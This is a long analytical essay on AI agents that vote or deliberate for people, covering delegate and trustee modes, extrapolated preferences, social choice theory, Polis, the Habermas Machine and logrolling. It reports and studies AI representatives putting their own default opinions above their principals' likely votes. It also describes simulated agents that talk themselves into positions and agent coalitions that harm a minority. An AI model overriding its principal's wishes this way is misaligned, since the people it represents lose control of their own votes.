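The trustee chose the option with the higher U. The weight w runs from 0, where only the short term counts, to 1, where only the long term does. In a second version, a model scored each of the next six five-year periods, and the software multiplied each score by a discount factor once for every earlier period. A factor near 1 gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

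One of the fictional voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a yes 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no 75 and 50. Her vote then depends on w:

yes: 55(1 − w) + 70w = 55 + 15w

no: 75(1 − w) + 50w = 75 − 25w

Yes wins if w is above 0.5. Maria's vote therefore depends on w, which the builder picks, and nothing in her biography gives the right value.

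The table shows how often votes on contested issues matched the model's default, the vote it gave with nobody to represent.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the movement came from Republicans, whose votes matched the default 19% of the time under a delegate and 62% under a trustee. Independents went from 78% to 81%, and Democrats fell from 92% to 86%, so the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. Agreement with the default also rose more among people earning under $50,000 (from 54% to 76%) than among those earning over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%).

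On the issues where experts agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across the five issues rose from 68% to 87%. The gain was 17 points for Claude Sonnet but only 4 for Claude Haiku, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse as a trustee.

The design can't separate better-informed votes from more biased ones, so the apparent trade of more bias for better information may not be real. The models' defaults almost always agreed with the experts, so a trustee that weighed the evidence would have voted much the same way as one that followed its default. A better test would include issues where the model's default is wrong.

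The trustees also considered only what a person would gain. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a staunch Republican in poor health, would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it voted for the pension because the money would help her. Margaret might know the money would help her and still think the pension is wrong. Low earners gain more than others from public pensions, housing and healthcare, which could explain part of their shift even if the model has no political bias.

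Some of the shift in the smaller models seems to come from a tendency to vote yes. On the ten contested proposals as first worded, where GPT-4o mini's default was nearly always yes, its trustee votes matched its default 94% of the time, compared with only 51% on the opposite versions of those proposals. It voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of all 100 people and to ban it on behalf of almost all of them. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default at similar rates on the two versions, 74% and 70%, so its drift towards its default is harder to explain this way.

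All four models are old now. The voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether they would have wanted a trustee. The experiment is best read as a warning that telling an agent to pursue someone's interests may make it rely more on its own opinions.

### Voting as a better-informed principal would

Between the two modes, an agent could vote as its principal would if she knew more. Such an agent would respect her values, unlike a trustee that considers only her gains, and would avoid copying her mistakes. In their proposal for shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually do this for investors, giving them some of the benefits of an investors' assembly without the cost of holding one.

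Philosophers call the choices someone would make under better conditions her idealised preferences. The conditions usually include knowing the relevant facts, reasoning without errors and having time to reflect. Peter Railton refined this idea in a way that matters for voting, by asking what the informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. Suppose the council proposes a study of how a car charge would affect traffic. A fully informed resident would have no use for the study because she would already know the answer, but she would want her actual self to vote for it.

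The best-known version of this idea in writing about AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the box containing the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of all humanity, meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point from which humanity could choose something better, and said he might scrap the idea within a year.

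His essay describes three ways that working out a person's volition can go wrong, which are useful warnings even for someone building a much less ambitious agent. Spread means that the result is unpredictable, and muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Suppose a resident opposes the charge because she thinks it applies to her night shifts, when it actually ends at six in the evening. The distance is short, because she would change her mind as soon as someone told her. It would be much greater if she would support the charge only after a year of studying transport economics.

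A resident who opposes the charge could read either of two accurate briefings. From one, she would learn how much the charge would reduce exhaust fumes outside schools and how many asthma attacks that would prevent. From the other, she would learn that cleaners and carers who drive in before the buses start would pay the most. She would support the charge after reading the first briefing but still oppose it after reading the second. If an agent asks how she would vote "if better informed", the answer depends on which briefing it assumes she has read.

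Imagining that she reads both briefings may not settle how she would vote, because her vote could depend on which she reads first. If she starts with the air briefing, she may see the charge as a way to protect children, and treat the cleaners' costs as a detail that a discount could fix. If she starts with the costs briefing, she may see it as a tax on the low-paid and wonder whether less polluting buses would improve the air as much. She has the same facts either way but ends up with opposite votes. Adding more briefings doesn't necessarily help, because five briefings can be read in 120 different orders.

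An agent could simulate all 120 orders. If she ended up supporting the charge in 115 of them, the agent would have some reason to vote yes. If she supported it in only 60, she would have no informed view for the agent to find. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is that the AI leaves the problem open and calls a human instead of guessing. He also wanted the AI to be slower to act on an extrapolated wish than to hold back because of one. That caution is harder to apply to a council vote, where a no also has consequences, such as another year of dirty air.

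A second objection is that the idealised self may have little in common with the actual person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist absorbed by an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might become someone like the computer scientist, but it is unclear why that person's wishes should count as his. Similarly, a resident who had mastered every study of road pricing might no longer care about the things that make her oppose the charge now. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he asked whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become.

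The principal also can't check the result. Her agent may tell her that she would support the charge if she knew what it knows. She can test that claim only by learning what it knows, and then she can vote for herself. If she reads everything and still disagrees, the agent can reply that she hasn't reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't be allowed to make this kind of reply. In his view, when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition over Fred's own protests. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He believed that different precautions would apply to a superintelligence, but a company's voting agent is much more like the politician.

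### Whether models can predict a change of mind

To vote as its principal would if she were informed, an agent has to predict how she would respond to information, which is harder than predicting what she thinks now. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models can do this, using America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters answered the same questions before and after studying balanced briefings and discussing them. They gave five models each voter's demographic details and the briefings, then compared the changes in the models' answers with the changes in the voters' answers.

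None of the models accurately simulated how deliberation changed people's views. On questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether they think clearly, real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile by 0.50. Simulated voters from Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, though it still got the direction of change wrong on 12 of 47 questions. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change that real deliberation produced.

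The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real participants also talked to each other and questioned experts. But Jang and colleagues found similar problems when models simulated the Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and was 59.2% after three days of deliberation. In five of six models, support fell by as much as 28 points when the simulated participants read summaries of the arguments. After simulated discussion, most simulated participants in all six models favored halting construction.

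The same study shows how easily such a simulation can go wrong. The researchers gave each simulated participant an argument against its current position and varied the supposed source. When they attributed the argument to the participant's own earlier statements, 81% to 93% switched sides. An agent that writes out its principal's imagined reflections, then reads them back as her own thoughts, could persuade itself of almost any position.

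Predicting how people change their minds may not be much easier on less heated subjects. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used topics such as weight-loss drugs, chosen partly because they weren't so tied to people's identities that people would refuse to change their minds. Participants rated a statement, read three messages from Reddit and rated it again, and the models struggled to predict how the ratings changed.

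These simulations mostly relied on a few demographic facts. Long interviews improve predictions of people's current views, and they might also improve predictions of how those views would change. Until someone shows that they do, a builder shouldn't let an agent cast votes based on a prediction that its principal would change her mind. The agent can still use such predictions to decide what to show her. If it predicts that the air briefing would change her vote, it can send her both briefings and see whether she changes it.

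### Four rules for unsettled issues

A builder can avoid most of this guesswork by giving the agent a rule for votes on which the principal has no settled view. The agent could abstain, ask her, vote and flag the vote as a guess, or follow a person or party she has named.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose 30% of residents firmly support the charge, 35% firmly oppose it, and 35% have no settled view. If the agents of undecided residents abstain, the charge gets 30/65, or 46%, and fails. Now suppose that they all vote using a model that favours the charge, and follow its default 72% of the time, as Claude Sonnet's trustees did. The charge gets

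0.30 + (0.35 × 0.72) ≈ 0.55

and passes with 55%. Flagging the votes as guesses would change this only if many residents read the flags and overruled their agents.

Asking keeps the decision with the principal, but it takes her time. If the council votes 400 times a year and she is undecided on 250, three minutes on each would take her twelve and a half hours. She might be willing to spend one hour, which is enough for 20 votes. The agent should ask about the votes that affect her most or that the council can't easily reverse. It should send her the case for each side, and the builder should randomise which side comes first. Randomising won't remove the effect of order on any one resident, but it will stop the same side from benefiting across the whole city.

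Having the agent follow someone the principal trusts works well for technical issues, such as which accounting standard the council should use. People already vote this way when they follow a party or a union. The principal could name a cycling group for road issues and her neighbour, a teacher, for school issues, and she can easily check that the agent did as she asked. The rule fails when the person or group she named has no position on the issue, or has changed in ways she hasn't noticed, so the agent should ask her to renew each choice from time to time.

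| Rule | Best for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Issues that mostly affect other people | Residents with settled views decide for everyone |
| Ask | Important or irreversible decisions | The briefing shapes the answer |
| Vote and flag | Minor decisions that are easy to reverse | Undecided votes follow the model's default |
| Follow a named person or party | Technical issues | The person's views no longer fit the principal's |

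A sensible default would be for the model to ask her about important issues, follow a named person on the others if she has chosen one, and otherwise abstain. Voting and flagging is the riskiest of the four options because it lets the model's own leanings influence the vote the most, so it should be off unless she turns it on.

### How to compare the rules

Nobody seems to have compared these rules on real people. A city could recruit 2,000 residents and ask them twice, two weeks apart, about ten real proposals, with "no opinion" as one of the answers. Anyone who chose "no opinion" or changed sides would count as undecided on that proposal. Researchers would randomly assign 400 residents to each of the four rules and 400 to an agent that voted the way it predicted they would if they were better informed. After the agents had voted, all residents would read balanced briefings, discuss them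 in small groups with experts available, and vote for themselves.

The researchers could then see how often each agent's vote matched its principal's considered vote. Abstentions can't match a vote, so they should also compare the citywide result under each rule with the result of the considered votes. Recording the time each rule took would show whether asking was worth the trouble.

Randomising the order of the briefings would show how often people have no single informed view. If 58% of those who read the air briefing first supported the charge, compared with 46% of those who read the costs briefing first, then order alone determined the vote of at least 12% of residents. No agent could have represented those people's informed view correctly, because that view depended on which briefing they read first.

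Using considered votes as the standard still assumes that people want their agents to vote as they would after a weekend of study. Some may prefer an agent that follows their first instinct, or one that leaves the decision to people who care more. The researchers should therefore show each resident how her agent voted, how she voted after deliberating and how much time she spent, then ask which rule she would choose for her agent the following year.

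## Combining the values of many people

Suppose the earlier steps have all worked, and every resident's agent knows exactly how its principal ranks the options for cars in the city centre. The city still needs a rule for turning those rankings into one decision, and different rules can pick different options from the same rankings. Take 100 residents in three blocs:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
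|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Charge | Ban | Do nothing |
| 33 | Ban | Do nothing | Charge |
| 32 | Do nothing | Charge | Ban |

The 33 most want to ban cars from the centre, but they prefer no change to a charge, because a charge would let richer drivers buy their way in. The 32 most want no change, but they would rather pay a charge than be banned from driving in.

The charge beats the ban by 67 to 33, and the ban beats doing nothing by 68 to 32. But doing nothing beats the charge by 65 to 35. Whatever the city chooses, about two-thirds of residents would prefer one particular alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

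If the option with the most first choices wins, the city gets the charge. If the option with the fewest last places wins, it gets the ban, which only 32 residents rank last. Many councils settle the details of a proposal before they vote on whether to adopt it. Under that procedure, the charge would beat the ban and then lose to doing nothing. A chair who knew the rankings could get any of the three results by choosing which two options to put to the vote first. Nobody has lied, and no agent has misread its principal, so better value elicitation wouldn't help.

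### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid this kind of trouble. He considered rules that take a ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he thought such a rule should meet. For each condition, the last column of the table gives a rule that fails it.

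| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting, used only when people's rankings fit a suitable pattern |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y | One fixed ranking, whatever people want |
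| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everyone else wants | Copying one person's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | Giving points for each place in a person's ranking |

Arrow proved that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. A more intelligent AI system can't find a rule that he overlooked, because the proof covers every possible rule. Majority voting meets all five conditions when there are only two options, so a referendum between the charge and doing nothing would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide to leave the ban off the ballot.

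Weakening one of Arrow's conditions doesn't always help. For example, we could require the group's strict preferences to be consistent but not its ties. The group could then be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but still prefer x to z. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule that allows this and meets Arrow's other conditions gives at least some of the group's members a veto.

The points method is more practical. In the version called the Borda count, a first choice among three options gets two points and a second choice gets one. The charge scores 102, the ban 101 and doing nothing 97. Suppose six of the 33 residents who want a ban switch to putting doing nothing first and the ban second. Doing nothing rises to 103, the ban falls to 95 and the charge stays at 102, so the city does nothing. Nobody has changed how they rank the charge against doing nothing, but the group's ranking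 of those two has reversed, which the independence condition forbids.

If the six still want the ban most, they have also gained by lying, because they prefer doing nothing to the charge. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies to any rule that accepts every combination of rankings and picks one winner without using chance, if at least three options can win. Unless such a rule always picks one particular person's favourite, somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

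Choosing one resident's ballot at random would remove the incentive to lie, but it could impose an option that 99% of residents hate. In ordinary elections, few voters know enough about everyone else to find a lie that would get them a better result. An AI representative that could predict other residents' rankings would find one much more easily, so the builder has to decide whether AI representatives may submit rankings that differ from the real rankings of the residents they represent.

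The most attractive solution is to hope that people's preferences are single-peaked. This means the options fit on a line, such as from least to most strict, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. This rule also gives nobody a reason to lie about their favourite.

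If the options are ordered from doing nothing, through the charge, to the ban, the 33 residents break the pattern because they prefer both ends to the middle. Reordering the options doesn't help, since no order makes a cycle like this one single-peaked (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). But if a generous discount led the 33 to rank the charge second, it would beat the ban by 67 to 33 and doing nothing by 68 to 32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern. A city can therefore encourage such a shift through discussion, but can't rely on it happening.

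### Adding up how much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings, whereas an agent's profile can also record how much a resident cares about each option. It seems natural to add up these amounts across residents and choose the option with the highest total. This drops Arrow's assumption that rankings are the only input, rather than breaking any of his five conditions. He assumed this because he saw "no sense" in adding one person's utility, or satisfaction, to another's.

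Suppose two residents each give the charge 60 out of 100 and doing nothing 50, while a third gives the charge 30 and doing nothing 45. The charge wins by 150 points to 145. If the third resident had felt the same way but used numbers twice as large, her scores would have been 60 and 90, and doing nothing would have won by 190 to 180. To know which scores are right, the city has to know how a 15-point difference for her compares with a 10-point difference for somebody else, a comparison that rankings don't require.

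Giving everyone the same 100 points to divide assumes, without checking, that they all have the same amount at stake. A retired resident who never drives may have very little to lose, while a carer might lose a day's pay every month.

Scores also reward exaggeration. The third resident can get her way by scoring the charge at 0 and doing nothing at 100. If the other two respond by scoring the charge at 100 and doing nothing at 0, the charge wins by 200 to 100. This is the same as a two-to-one majority vote, so the scores no longer show how strongly each resident feels. An agent could estimate that strength from a resident's past choices instead of asking for a number, but residents who knew this could change how they answered its other questions.

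Intensity is easier to use in bargaining, which only requires each side to prefer the deal by its own measure.

### When the reasons and the decision disagree

Combining people's reasons causes a different problem. Suppose three councillors agree that the city should adopt the charge only if it would clean the air and a discount would protect low-paid commuters.

| | Would it clean the air? | Would the discount work? | Adopt the charge? |
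|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the council votes on the charge itself, it rejects the charge but can't give a reason that most councillors accept. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, it adopts a charge that two of the three councillors oppose. Councillor B could then block the charge by pretending to doubt that it would clean the air.

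Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, count everyone equally, treat every question alike, and always return complete and consistent answers.

This matters for any AI system that collects people's reasons and then works out a policy. Each step of its argument might have majority support even though most residents reject its recommendation. The city therefore has to decide beforehand whether residents are voting on the reasons or on the result, and tell them which.

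### Why a thousand copies are no wiser than one

When a question has a right answer, such as whether the charge would cut traffic by a tenth, a group can do better than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

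P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. As *n* grows, P approaches 1. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time,

P = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 64.8%

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority vote can be more or less accurate than the individual voters. If 101 people vote independently between two options and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

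Identical copies of one model gain nothing from numbers. If the model is right 60% of the time and every copy gives the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, whether there are three copies or a million. Partial copying does a lot of damage too. Suppose that on half of all questions the agents share one answer, and on the other half they judge independently. With 101 agents, the majority is right

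0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79%

of the time, and adding more agents can never raise this above 80%.

AI representatives seem to give similar opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents give opinions for their users. It reports how similar in meaning the opinions on a topic were, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of those. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, but these results suggest that buying agents from several companies may not make their mistakes independent. If 100,000 agents agree about what the charge would do to traffic, the city shouldn't treat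 that as 100,000 independent pieces of evidence.

### Agreement across opposing groups

Software can help with a different task, which is finding out what people who usually disagree have in common. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants read short statements by other participants and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own. The software places people on a two-dimensional map, where those who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into groups. It then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees:

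GAC = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_G

Suppose residents fall into a group of 70 and a group of 30. One statement is supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, and another by 70% and 65%. Both have about 69% support overall, but the first scores 0.18 and the second 0.46. Under this formula, a small group can lower a statement's score nearly as much as a large one can.

This protects a minority only if it forms a group on the map. If five residents in wheelchairs need to reach the centre by car, and their other opinions scatter them across both groups, a statement supporting a total ban could score highly even though all five reject it. The score also depends on the number of groups. Support of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five.

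*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by constitutional AI, which fine-tunes a model to follow a written list of principles. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones that training couldn't carry out, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Polis found two groups of voters.

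The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then trained one model on each list. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

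*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The cut-off partly answers the objection, because no group's share can exceed 1, so a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group supported it, which is much more than a bare majority. But a statement could still pass if more than a quarter of one group rejected it, and those people would get the same model as everyone else. The sample also left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because their answers had caused problems in trial runs, even though these people may also have to live with AI systems.

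Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle. The city would have an equivalent gap if the public voted on the terms of the charge and nobody then checked the scheme against them.

### A few statements that represent many people

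Polis can choose only among statements that somebody has already written. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that uses a language model to write new ones. Participants explain their views in their own words. The model predicts how much each participant would agree with any given statement, and it writes statements that a chosen group of participants would probably like.

To sum up the views of 100 residents in five statements, the software first looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20. It adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 residents who like it most, and repeats the process with the rest. The researchers' own trial reduced the free-text opinions of 100 people to five statements.

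The method aims for proportional representation. Under its basic guarantee, called justified representation, if at least 20 of the 100 residents would all agree with the same statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the final list. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, whether or not someone has proposed it, while an ordinary election can only be fair between the candidates who stand.

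The guarantee requires the list to satisfy only one member of a large enough group. If 20 night-shift workers would all support a free hour after midnight, the list could satisfy one of them and ignore the other 19. A group of 15 is too small to be guaranteed anything. The researchers also prove a stronger version that takes account of how much people agree. Both versions assume that the model does both of its jobs perfectly. If it never proposes the free hour, nobody will notice that the guarantee has failed. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), describes a working version built on GPT-4o and reports that the model is weakest at writing statements, the more demanding job. The software tries to compensate by considering many candidate statements.

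The result is a list of views, some of which will conflict. A council could use the list to check that it had heard from every sizeable group, but it would still have to choose a policy.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to get groups to agree on a single statement. Their system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

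About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and ordinary software combines the predictions as if they were votes. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again.

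The software combines rankings by the Schulze method, which compares options through chains of majorities and scores each chain by its smallest majority. In the car example, the charge loses directly to doing nothing, 65 to 35. But it beats the ban with 67 votes, and the ban beats doing nothing with 68, so the chain from the charge to doing nothing has a strength of 67. This is more than 65, so the charge wins. The method violates Arrow's independence condition, and in this case it overrides the 65 residents who prefer doing nothing to the charge. One advantage is that nearly identical drafts can't split the vote.

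The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, 75 groups compared the system's statements with a human mediator's, and participants preferred the system's 56% of the time. The researchers picked each mediator at random from the group, gave them some training, and offered a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, so the result shows that the system can beat a motivated amateur. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

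Participants preferred the statement revised after the criticisms to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time, and a further test showed that they didn't prefer it just because it came later. Group members' positions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its share.

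The system maximises endorsement, and people can endorse a statement that decides nothing. All three blocs in the city might accept that "we should reduce traffic without punishing people on low incomes" and still disagree about the charge. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement and found that none was best both at representing the agents' views and at giving a policymaker something to act on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. The paper concludes that participants also need to be able to trace, challenge and change how a system uses their words.

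*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, considers what it would take to use the system in real politics. It starts from a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Ideally, a democracy would have wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion, but existing methods usually achieve only two of the three. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote without requiring any discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses issues carefully but has few members.

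One proposal for participation would split 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has tested this, and working in stages could distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could determine the final statement. A minority with four members at every table would have 400 supporters and lose everywhere. The system looks for common ground rather than counting votes, so the distortion should be smaller, but this would need testing.

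Equality depends largely on the model that predicts people's rankings. If it is less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will represent their views less well. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. They say the system uses rankings because an earlier version required comparing how strongly different people felt, and could have rewarded those who exaggerated. That version added up predicted scores or, in some tests, considered only the least satisfied person.

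The system does not check whether an opinion rests on a false belief. An AI assistant could brief people before they write or help them express themselves, but the researchers warn that it might also push them towards a conclusion someone has chosen in advance.

### Reconstructing what a party thinks

Combining views from public records takes none of the participants' time. Gudiño-Rosero tried this with 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. A language model used their votes, their speeches and their parties' documents from 2003 to 2023 to map which policies each lawmaker had supported or opposed and whom those policies affected. An agent for each lawmaker then used the map to write a position on each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. Each position had to match the lawmaker's recorded vote on the proposal.

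For each party and proposal, another model combined these positions into short statements. It wrote four drafts, the agents rated them from 1 to 5 and said what was missing, and the model revised the best one. After five rounds, the researchers compared the results with the party's official press release. They had grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they voted, and they counted a faction as covered if its agents gave a statement an average of at least 3.75:

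coverage = factions covered / all factions

A faction of two lawmakers therefore counted as much as a faction of 20. The table shows how often the AI statements covered clearly more factions than the press release. The researchers repeated the comparison with ratings based on what lawmakers had said about the proposals in parliament. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases, where 1 means perfect agreement.

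| Party | AI did better, using past records | AI did better, using speeches | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not given |

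Overall, the AI statements did better in 47 of 62 cases using past records and 29 of 42 using speeches. However, the final statements were judged by agents rather than lawmakers, and the same agents had told the model how to improve them, an advantage the press office never had. The low correlations for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party suggest that their agents did not represent those lawmakers' views well, so the Centre's nine wins out of ten are weaker evidence than they seem.

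Press releases also have a different purpose, since parties use them to persuade voters and appear united. A statement that every faction recognises can make a party harder to judge, because it may hide a dispute that voters would want to know about. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future versions should state the party's recommendation and list the points on which its members disagree. The method leaves out ordinary party members and any view that a lawmaker has never expressed on the record.

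### Fixing the rule before the vote

A city could use these systems to prepare a decision, then put it to a vote. Polis might show that both drivers and cyclists want more night buses, and a mediator could draft a charge that included the buses. Residents or their agents would then rank a few specific options, including doing nothing.

The city should announce its voting rule before anyone can know or predict the rankings. Otherwise, an official with a good model of all 100 residents in the example could choose the charge, the ban or no change, and then find a reasonable-sounding rule that produced that result. The more accurately AI systems predict people's votes, the earlier the city has to commit to a rule.

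The council should also publish the result for every pair of options. If the charge won by the Schulze method, residents would see that 65 out of 100 had preferred to do nothing. The council could still go ahead under the rule it had announced, but it couldn't claim that most residents preferred the charge to doing nothing. It could also look for a better proposal by starting with the 33 residents who ranked the charge last, because their objections created the cycle.

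## AI representatives that deliberate and bargain

Agents that can talk to each other can bargain as well as submit rankings. One agent may give way on an issue its principal barely cares about in return for support on one she cares about a lot.

Suppose a committee has three members, each with an AI representative, and two bills to vote on. Bill X would build a tram stop near the first member's home, and bill Y would open a library near the second's. The table shows how many points each bill is worth to each member. We assume for now that a point means the same to everyone.

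| | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill X | +6 | −1 | −2 | +3 |
| Bill Y | −1 | +6 | −2 | +3 |
| Both bills | +5 | +5 | −4 | +6 |

Under majority rule, each bill fails two votes to one, although its benefits outweigh its costs. But both bills pass if the first member's agent votes for Y in exchange for the second's vote for X, a trade that political scientists call logrolling.

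Now suppose the third member lives beside both building sites and would lose 6 points on each bill instead of 2. The other two gain just as much from the trade, so it still passes. The members get +5, +5 and −12, a total of −2. The two agents that made the deal served their principals well in both cases, but in this one they left the committee worse off overall.

A profile of yes and no answers is identical in both versions because the first member still wants only X, the second only Y, and the third neither. An agent with such a profile can't find or judge the trade, since the profile doesn't show whether the first member would accept Y to get X. If Y left her 8 points worse off instead of 1, her answers would be the same, but the trade would hurt her.

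Requiring unanimity would protect the third member, but it would block the trade in both versions. A bigger package might get her vote. Suppose the original values hold and a third bill, Z, gives her 5 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Passing all three bills would leave the members with +4, +4 and +1. The agents could find this package only if they knew what she would want in return.

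The agents also need a way to hold each other to their promises. If the committee votes on X first, the first member gets her tram stop and would then gain a point by breaking her promise on Y. The committee can prevent this by voting on the bills as a package, or software can cast the promised votes automatically.

Language-model agents can form a majority that harms a minority without any instruction to do so. In one simulation from *LLM Economist* (2025), three workers elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

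### Thirty agents in a chamber

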